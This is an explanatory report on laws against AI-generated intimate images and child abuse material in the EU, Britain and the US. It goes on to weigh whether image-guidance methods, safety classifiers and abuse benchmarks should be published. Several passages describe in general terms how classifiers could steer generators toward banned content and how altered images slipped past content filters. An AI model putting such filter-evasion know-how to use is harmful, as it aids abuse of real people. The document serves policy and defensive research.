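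On balance, the arguments justify automatic checks on hosted generators and public posts, with human review of the results. Current laws mostly permit or encourage such checks without explicitly requiring them.

### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban. For adults, it covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent to that specific creation or edit. The ban applies whether a prompt, fine-tuning or a classifier's gradient produced the material.

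A provider (a company or person that supplies an AI system) breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for making such material. A general-purpose image editor can also fall under the ban, but only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and it is reasonably foreseeable that it will produce such material reproducibly and without significant technical modification.

Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected generator for shoe advertisements does not break the ban, even if the generator once produces a nude picture by accident.

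The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so national criminal law is mainly what applies when a teenager at home makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise producing and then publishing such pictures where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply. The directive does not require them to punish someone who makes a picture and keeps it private.

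National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two usually applies, but the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The rules differ again for slightly larger companies, called "small mid-caps". The table gives the maximum fine for some invented companies. It also covers the EU's separate duty to mark AI output, for which the limits are 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover.

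| Type of company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine under the ban | Maximum fine under the marking duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million |
| Large | €300 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €3 million |
| Small | €5 million | €350,000 | €150,000 |

A small nudification site therefore risks a much smaller fine than a large company with a badly protected editor, although Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small sites. An offshore operator may not pay at all. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day after the ban took effect is too soon to judge it, but the operators had known about it since the summer.

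The Commission is also putting pressure on companies that lead users to these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they had assessed and reduced the risk of spreading nudification apps. Such requests don't mean the companies have broken the law.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

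The explanatory part of the European Union's regulation lists examples of what safeguards "could include": cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, checking prompts, filtering the output, restricting use, detecting abuse and giving people a way to report pictures. Abuse detection is therefore a recognised safeguard, but not a compulsory one. Such explanations help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties of their own.

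Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must account for foreseeable workarounds, unless these involve significant technical modification. Euronews reported in May that companies would have to build "permanent safety blocks" into their software. The final text is more flexible, since the standard is what is reasonable for each system.

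The binding part also requires safeguards to correct any misuse that the provider observes or that people report. This requirement alone might encourage a company not to look for misuse, but a company that collects no evidence of misuse would find it hard to show that its safeguards work. A large hosted service will therefore probably need some detection in practice. For providers that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, the explanation specifically mentions following up and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

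Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them on private computers, so the main safeguards are changes made to the model before release, such as data filtering and concept removal. The regulation allows for this limitation to some extent, because the assessment of a provider's corrective measures depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

It is harder to say whether the generator's developer is responsible when a user steers it with a classifier and a reference image. The user changes the program that runs the denoising steps but not the weights. If this counts as a significant technical modification, the developer is probably not responsible for the result. The answer might be different if someone has packaged the method so that it works with one click. The regulation doesn't settle this. The European Commission has published draft guidelines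 on the ban, which are open for comments until 8 January 2027.

A provider may still offer a system intended for sexual images of real people who consent, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. This requirement partly addresses the complaint that victims have to prove they never agreed. It also gives an honest provider evidence to show an investigator.

Free expression was part of the debate from the start. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the EU agreed on the text, supported a ban only for systems without adequate safeguards and said the ban should generally not cover pictures of people who don't exist. The final rules for adult images largely follow both suggestions, except that they also ban systems intended for abuse. The regulation describes the ban as a justified interference with freedom of expression because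 it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented.

### The duty to mark AI output

The AI Act separately requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

Jarovsky notes that the marks must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the original, are exempt. Brightening a portrait might be exempt, but replacing the person's body would not. Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

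These duties help more against fabricated news pictures than against intimate image abuse. A "made with AI" label doesn't make a nude picture of a real person acceptable, and abusers can often remove or avoid the mark. Marks could still help an investigator identify which company's tool someone used.

### British law and the investigation into X

In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to share one, was already a crime when the Grok pictures appeared, whether or not AI had made the image. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime to create such an image without consent or to ask for one to be made. British law therefore covers pictures that stay on one person's computer, though police will rarely learn of them without a report or a search.

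Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X about the Grok pictures on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It is examining whether X did enough to assess and reduce the risk that such pictures would spread on its network, and whether it removed illegal ones quickly. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported an update in October 2026, which suggests the case was still open nine months after it began.

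Telecompaper also reported that X was reviewing users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content faster, based on X's first quarterly report to Ofcom. The regulator still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down illegal material.

Other regulators are investigating. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and Grok's developer, xAI, on 3 February. It is considering whether they processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards against harmful edited images.

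Ofcom's powers come from the Online Safety Act, which mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover every picture the chatbot makes.

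As a result, Ofcom could investigate X, where users shared Grok's pictures, but said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had effective age checks for pornographic material. Someone who used a standalone chatbot to digitally undress a colleague in a photo would commit a crime, but Ofcom might have no power to act against the company whose system made the picture. The government said it would look at how the law should regulate chatbots.

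In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading on their platforms. Its 2025 proposals had included hash matching for intimate images, which would mean that the regulator expects certain platforms to detect known pictures.

Testing a generator's safeguards can be illegal, because a test that produces child sexual abuse material creates a criminal image. In November 2025, the British government proposed a scheme to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. It also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The EU's ban allows tests for child sexual abuse material, but only where national law recognises a defence for the people doing them. The ban has no matching exception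 for images of adults, so researchers would be safer testing with invented people, as BODYBENCH did.

### The law in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It does not punish someone just for making such an image. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. Since May 2026, social media and similar websites have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice.

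Shultz and colleagues contrast this deadline, and a similar one in Britain, with EU law, which sets no fixed deadline. The 48 hours begin only with the notice, so the deadline doesn't help a victim who hasn't found the picture. The Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that they know of, and hash matching can help with this. Platforms are protected from liability when they remove a lawful picture in good faith, which makes quick removal easier but gives them little reason to protect satire or art.

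The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during what Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) called a widening uproar over the pictures on X. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* reported that the House had still not voted on it six months later.

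The bill would allow claims against people who produce or solicit a sexually explicit deepfake, distribute it, or possess it intending to distribute it. Victims would have ten years to sue. Terms.law's *DEFIANCE Act* explains that they could choose a fixed sum of 150,000 dollars, or 250,000 in aggravated cases, instead of proving their actual losses. The bill would not make platforms liable, so a victim would still have to identify the person responsible. Any records held by the company that hosted the generator could be decisive in identifying that person.

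### Offensive pictures that remain legal

The EU ban doesn't cover invented adults, cartoons or physically impossible bodies, and it allows realistic partial nudity as long as no intimate parts are visible and the picture shows no sexual activity. A fake photograph of a real colleague in an ordinary bikini would therefore usually fall outside the ban, even if she didn't consent to it. Many of the pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised in its study of Grok may fall outside it for the same reason. British law is somewhat broader, because its definition of an intimate image can include a person in underwear.

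The EU ban does not cover changing the background of an existing intimate picture, adding a heading or adjusting its brightness. The regulation treats an edit as manipulation only if it exposes more of the person's intimate parts or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Sharing the edited picture without consent may still be a crime.

The new rules do not ban gore, and they leave hateful imagery to national laws. The sexual deepfakes that Caitlin Roper described could fall under the EU ban, but the pictures showing her being tortured and murdered would do so only if they were also sexually explicit. National laws on threats or harassment might apply to those pictures.

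Platforms may remove lawful pictures under their own rules, and many do. When a detector finds a gory picture of an invented person, the platform is usually enforcing its own policy, so a warning label or an age limit may be a suitable response. If the picture appears to show the sexual abuse of a child, the platform should block it immediately and report it to the authorities.

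## Should such methods be published?

Publishing a method for steering image generators probably helps researchers, including those who build safeguards, more than it helps abusers, who have easier tools. Whether to release the weights of a robust safety classifier is harder to decide, because most abusers would struggle to train one themselves. The researchers who develop these methods have written very little about the difference between publishing a method and releasing weights.

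### What researchers write about misuse

Augustin and colleagues mention misuse in only half a sentence, writing that counterfactuals help to uncover a classifier's biases, but that "one can abuse them for unintended purposes as any conditional generative model". The comparison with other generative models seems fair for pictures of invented subjects, but it leaves out the harm that can be done to a real person shown in the reference image.

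Liu and colleagues write that image generation has as much potential for misuse as for good, and warn of fake pictures that mislead people. Deception is only part of the problem, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The warning is also very general, given that they tested their method partly on a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces.

Some developers of related methods avoid generating people in their experiments. They worry, for example, that someone could insert a public figure into a picture of a crime. They suggest watermarks and automatic filters as further protection, but anyone who runs such a method on their own computer can usually leave out both.

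Sevellec and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse methods like theirs to make misleading edited pictures of real people. As precautions, they cite using only handwritten digits and small photographs without identifiable people, and presenting CounterFlow as a tool for interpreting models, not for unrestricted image generation. The choice of pictures mainly protects people who might otherwise have appeared in the experiments, because the team plans to release its code and others could train the method on different pictures. Stating the intended purpose doesn't limit what people do with the code either. For now, the low quality of the results probably protects people better than either precaution.

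*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) calls it "astounding" how unquestioningly researchers had published major advances in making fake media, especially video. It also notes that many groups kept their code private, including the developers of Face2Face, a program that changes a person's facial expressions in a video. Whether a group releases its code can be a better sign of its caution than a paragraph at the end of its paper.

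### Do impact statements achieve anything?

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could also send a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited. It also cites an early count in which about 9 per cent of submissions had no statement and most of the others had one of about 100 words. Researchers whose papers were accepted without a statement then had to add one.

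In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from just "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10 per cent of the papers, from 25 per cent in theory to 1 per cent in work on the social aspects of machine learning.

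Statements in the 96 papers on computer vision, the field closest to image generation, averaged 166 words. Those in papers on language averaged 223, even excluding GPT-3. The conference's guidance may have encouraged short statements about methods like classifier guidance, because it allowed authors to write "not applicable" if their work was too general to have a particular foreseeable use. A method that works with any label fits this description well, although its generality also makes misuse possible.

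Ashurst and colleagues also found that an average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude because "we expect no negative effects" would count towards the negative total. Still, authors who want reviewers to accept a paper have a reason to play down its dangers.

Some authors examined the risks thoughtfully, and the requirement was new, so the results don't show how well such statements could work with better guidance. The analysis covers only what authors wrote, so it can't show whether writing a statement led anyone to add a safeguard, withhold code or abandon a project, which are the effects that matter most to a potential victim.

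In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they discussed possible negative effects. By 2024, the checklist also included a question about the safeguards authors had used when releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, with image generators as an example. This question is more useful because readers can check whether a safeguard exists. But it might not cover a method that steers someone else's generator, since the researchers may release only code.

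A statement written at the end of a project also comes too late to influence which research is done, although researchers can still change what they release. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, consider the choice of research directions a crucial part of preventing misuse. They also recommend that outside experts help assess proposals, because a specialist in image generation may know very little about harassment or fraud.

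A detailed statement can alert someone to a harmful use they hadn't considered, a risk that Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. But a vague warning gives companies and regulators nothing to act on. For image guidance, a sensible compromise is to name the likely victims and the type of harm without explaining how to cause it. Abusers already know that they can target real people, so they would learn almost nothing from a statement that names this danger.

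### The case for openness

Other researchers can find mistakes in a method if they can run it. Farid and colleagues ran the method of Augustin and colleagues and found reason to doubt that its pictures explain the classifier under study. If the method had stayed secret, developers might have relied on misleading explanations.

Published guidance methods have also helped several research teams build safeguards. Counterfactuals could help improve safety filters too. A developer could change a photograph until a snake filter stops flagging it, then check whether the change removed the snake or only the grass around it. A filter that has learned to react to grass will wrongly flag many photographs of gardens and miss some snakes.

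Restricting research has drawbacks beyond the lost science. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that it can leave a few groups in control of how the technology develops and cause public alarm by making an advance seem more dangerous than it is. Open publication also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories accountable.

### The case for restraint

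Publishing a method can gradually make abuse easier, even if the first version is hard to use. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe how people could generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone without technical skill do so. People who created fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could find. Generated faces removed that risk, and these people could use them without changing anything else about how they worked.

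Access to a technology can grow but rarely shrinks again, a process called an access ratchet. Authors who hold back their code can still release it later, but they can't take it back once it is out. If they are unsure how dangerous a release would be, this is a reason to wait, provided that something useful could happen in the meantime, such as an experiment that measures the risk.

Looking at each paper separately can also hide the danger. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of research become dangerous together. Classifier guidance with a reference image fits this pattern well, because it combines a generator, a robust classifier and a measure of distance, and researchers had good reasons to publish each of them. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe a "slow drip problem", in which a field advances by such small steps that nobody can say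 which one was dangerous.

The most serious objection to publication is that the people at risk never agreed to it. Unlike people invited to join a medical trial, they have no chance to refuse, and someone whose holiday photograph becomes a reference image may never hear of the method. University ethics boards don't solve this problem, because they mainly protect people who take part in a study, and US federal rules bar them from counting the long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research.

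Qiwei and colleagues address this problem with a principle from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, that the people who bear the risks of research should also share in its benefits. Their benchmark satisfies this principle fairly well, because better protection for photographs would help the likely targets of abuse. Visual counterfactuals satisfy it less well, because the benefits go first to people who develop or use classifiers, while the risk falls on anyone with a photograph online.

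### When does publication help defenders?

The same paper can help both abusers and the people trying to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that determine which group gains more. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as scientific progress, so a paper could help abusers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

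They ask whether potential attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether those attackers could use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also how many people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists and how hard it would be to introduce everywhere.

Their account explains why researchers often publish flaws in software. A company can usually fix the flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Attackers might also have found the flaw themselves. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building.

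A flaw in a hosted image generator is like one in software, but open-weight models are more like locks because the developer can't recall the copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to prevent than a software attack because it exploits ordinary social life. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody would want to give up. People share photographs of their faces for equally good reasons, and telling them to stop would put the burden on potential victims.

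Publishing a generator can help others detect its output, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this always compensates for the risk. For example, a system that detects artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their examples come mainly from text and speech, so the conclusion doesn't settle the question for image guidance.

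### Who gains from a paper, and who from an app?

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the authors release. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who want to make a certain kind of abusive picture, 50 could invent the method themselves, another 450 could rebuild it from a paper, another 1,500 could run finished code, and the remaining 8,000 would need an app.

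| What the authors release | People who gain the ability |
|---|---|
| The paper | 450 |
| The paper and the code | 1,950 |
| An app that anyone can use | 9,950 |

The figures for the paper and the code could be too low in the long run, because anyone who gains the ability might build and share an app. All three figures could also be far too high if most of the 10,000 people can already make the same pictures another way.

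This second point is the main argument for publishing guidance methods, but there is a good objection to one version of it. Researchers sometimes say a paper does no harm because another group would soon publish the same idea, or because it adds very little to the existing literature. If every group reasons like this, the field publishes everything, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

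The objection is weaker when people already have alternative tools. If researchers stopped publishing guidance methods, abusers could still use and fine-tune the open-weight generators they have downloaded. The case for publishing a new guidance method is therefore stronger today than in 2022, when Augustin and colleagues published theirs and capable open-weight generators had only just appeared.

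### Three things a researcher might release

The answers to these questions differ for a guidance method, the weights of a robust safety classifier, and a benchmark that tests protections against abuse.

| Question | Guidance method | Robust safety classifier's weights | Benchmark without abusive pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could abusers manage without it? | Yes, with easier tools | For many subjects, but few could train such a classifier | Yes |
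| What else would they need? | A generator, a suitable classifier and some skill | A generator and guidance code, both easy to find | A working abuse tool |
| What could defenders do with it? | Build safety guidance and examine classifiers | Filter pictures and study the filter's mistakes | Find out which protections fail |
| Would a limited release be enough for them? | Only partly, since others need to run the method | Often | Rarely, since others need to repeat the test |

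The answers favour publishing both the paper and the code for the guidance method. Abusers gain little from the warning, because anyone who sees a program turn a lynx into a cheetah can guess that other labels would work, while defenders benefit from the technique. The balance would change if the authors also supplied a classifier trained on offensive pictures or put the method behind a simple interface, because that would remove the main obstacles to abuse.

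The robust safety classifier is the hardest of the three to decide on. Publishing one would give a filter to small websites that may be unable to train their own, and would let outside researchers check it for unfair mistakes. But someone could also use the weights to guide a generator towards the banned content. Nobody seems to have measured how well this would work in practice, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

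Whether to publish also depends on the subject. An abuser who wants ordinary nudity hardly needs a classifier, but one that recognises obscure hateful symbols could supply information that neither the abuser nor the generator has. The argument for secrecy is strongest for child sexual abuse material, because very few people can legally hold the pictures needed to train a classifier to recognise it, and releasing the weights would give everyone else part of what the classifier had learned from them.

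The benefits of releasing a robust filter may be smaller than they seem. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on pictures with large, visible alterations. They found that adversarial training, which had prepared the classifiers for tiny changes, made them less accurate on these pictures. Public weights also make it easier to calculate changes that fool the filter.

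Detectors of AI-generated text pose a similar problem. The developers of Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, used their own detector to remove the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to learn from. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

The legal scholar Peter Swire compares publishing code with publishing a map of a minefield. Programmers can learn from outsiders who find flaws in their code, but an army learns almost nothing by publishing the map. A safety classifier falls between the two. Outsiders can find useful mistakes in it, but most of them could do so with access only to its scores, or with a copy they promise not to share. On balance, publicly releasing a robust safety classifier's weights seems hard to justify when these alternatives would serve most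 defenders.

A benchmark's contents can range from harmless test pictures to abusive images. Qiwei and colleagues released their code, the synthetic pictures of clothed adults and the instruction they gave the image editor. They withheld the nude pictures the tests produced and covered intimate parts in the examples they printed. They also studied several openly available programs that undress people in photographs or change their clothes, but did not name them, to avoid advertising them.

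The benchmark paper acknowledges that releasing the benchmark carries a risk. It defends including the instruction on the grounds that any user could write something similar in seconds, while other researchers couldn't repeat the tests without it. This defence is convincing because the instruction adds almost nothing to what an abuser can already do.

The benchmark also gave defenders information they lacked, since people could easily have trusted a protection that failed when they needed it. One remaining risk is that a score for how well a protection works also measures how well an abusive edit succeeds. Someone developing a nudification app could use it to compare versions, but they could do much the same by looking at the pictures. Publishing a benchmark that included the abusive results would be different, especially if they showed real people, because distributing it would itself be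 abuse.

### Between full release and secrecy

Ovadya and Whittlestone treat what to release, when to release it and who should receive it as separate decisions. They quote a 2019 Google policy of reviewing the risk of abuse before sharing research. In the review, Google considers the scale of the benefits and dangers, how new the work is and what could reduce the risk.

The developers of Face2Face published their method but not their code. Three years later, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone, nobody had turned the method into an easy-to-use product. This is one example, and the delay may have had other causes, such as a shortage of engineers who wanted to build one. Withholding code probably causes less delay today, because AI coding assistants could help someone rebuild a method from a paper. Sevellec and colleagues report that such assistants helped them write and debug parts of their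 own program. Withholding code also makes results harder for other researchers to check.

Stimberg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wanted to help others build better filters, so they published a set of altered images, but without the code that made them. They altered ImageNet photographs in 22 ways, some of them similar to those people had used to get banned pictures past Google's own filters. A person could still recognise the subject in nearly every case. The team set aside three of the alterations so that others could test classifiers on changes they had not been trained on.

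They released the altered pictures and the code for testing classifiers, but not the code that makes the alterations. They point out that they tuned the alterations to ImageNet pictures of one size, so anyone using them elsewhere would have to write new code and tune it again. They also argue that the remaining risk is small, because ordinary editing software can make similar alterations.

These two arguments conflict, because withholding the code prevents very little if abusers can already make the alterations easily. It probably still stops some people who would run a finished program but wouldn't write one. The paper also describes each alteration, so withholding the code mainly delays skilled readers.

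The compromise also limits defenders. They can't apply the same alterations to other pictures, and a fixed set of pictures can't adapt to a particular classifier as a real opponent would. The published pictures still show that a filter trained on known alterations may miss new ones. Classifiers trained on 19 of the alterations became very good at recognising pictures altered in those ways, but improved much less on the three that the team had set aside.

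Developers can give a model's weights only to people who ask for them. Grover's developers first shared the weights of their larger models with researchers who wrote to them, then released the weights to everyone several months later. How well this works depends on how well developers check applicants. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that researchers often had to look up applicants on the internet and guess whether they were honest. They propose shared vetting systems, in which someone who has passed a check could use all the material at a certain level of risk.

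Restricted release suits a robust safety classifier quite well, because a website that needs a filter or a university that wants to study one can identify itself and accept conditions on its use. But a single recipient can leak the file, and the developer can't then withdraw it. For the most sensitive classifiers, it would be safer to let approved users send pictures to a hosted copy and receive only the scores.

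Developers can delay release, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released larger versions in stages. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that an abuser could easily do the same. One of them criticised the delay of several months, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

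As with software, delaying publication gives a company time to correct a flaw, so a researcher who discovers that a hosted editor's safeguards fail should normally tell the company before publishing. A delay helps much less with an open-weight generator whose users won't install a correction. Authors can also tie the release to an event, such as another group publishing the same method, or review the decision every few months. But if nobody is working on a defence, the method will be just as dangerous when the delay ends.

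Some tests require things the public shouldn't have, such as the weights of a classifier for child sexual abuse material or permission to try to make a generator produce such material. The scheme that the British government proposed in 2025 would let approved organisations run these tests legally. They could then publish how often the safeguards failed without publishing the requests or the pictures. Readers couldn't check those figures, so a second approved group should ideally repeat the tests.

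If the company that made the generator also decides who receives approval, it can exclude its critics. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that outside bodies could manage common rules for release, which would reduce the risk of misuse without letting a few laboratories control who may study their work.
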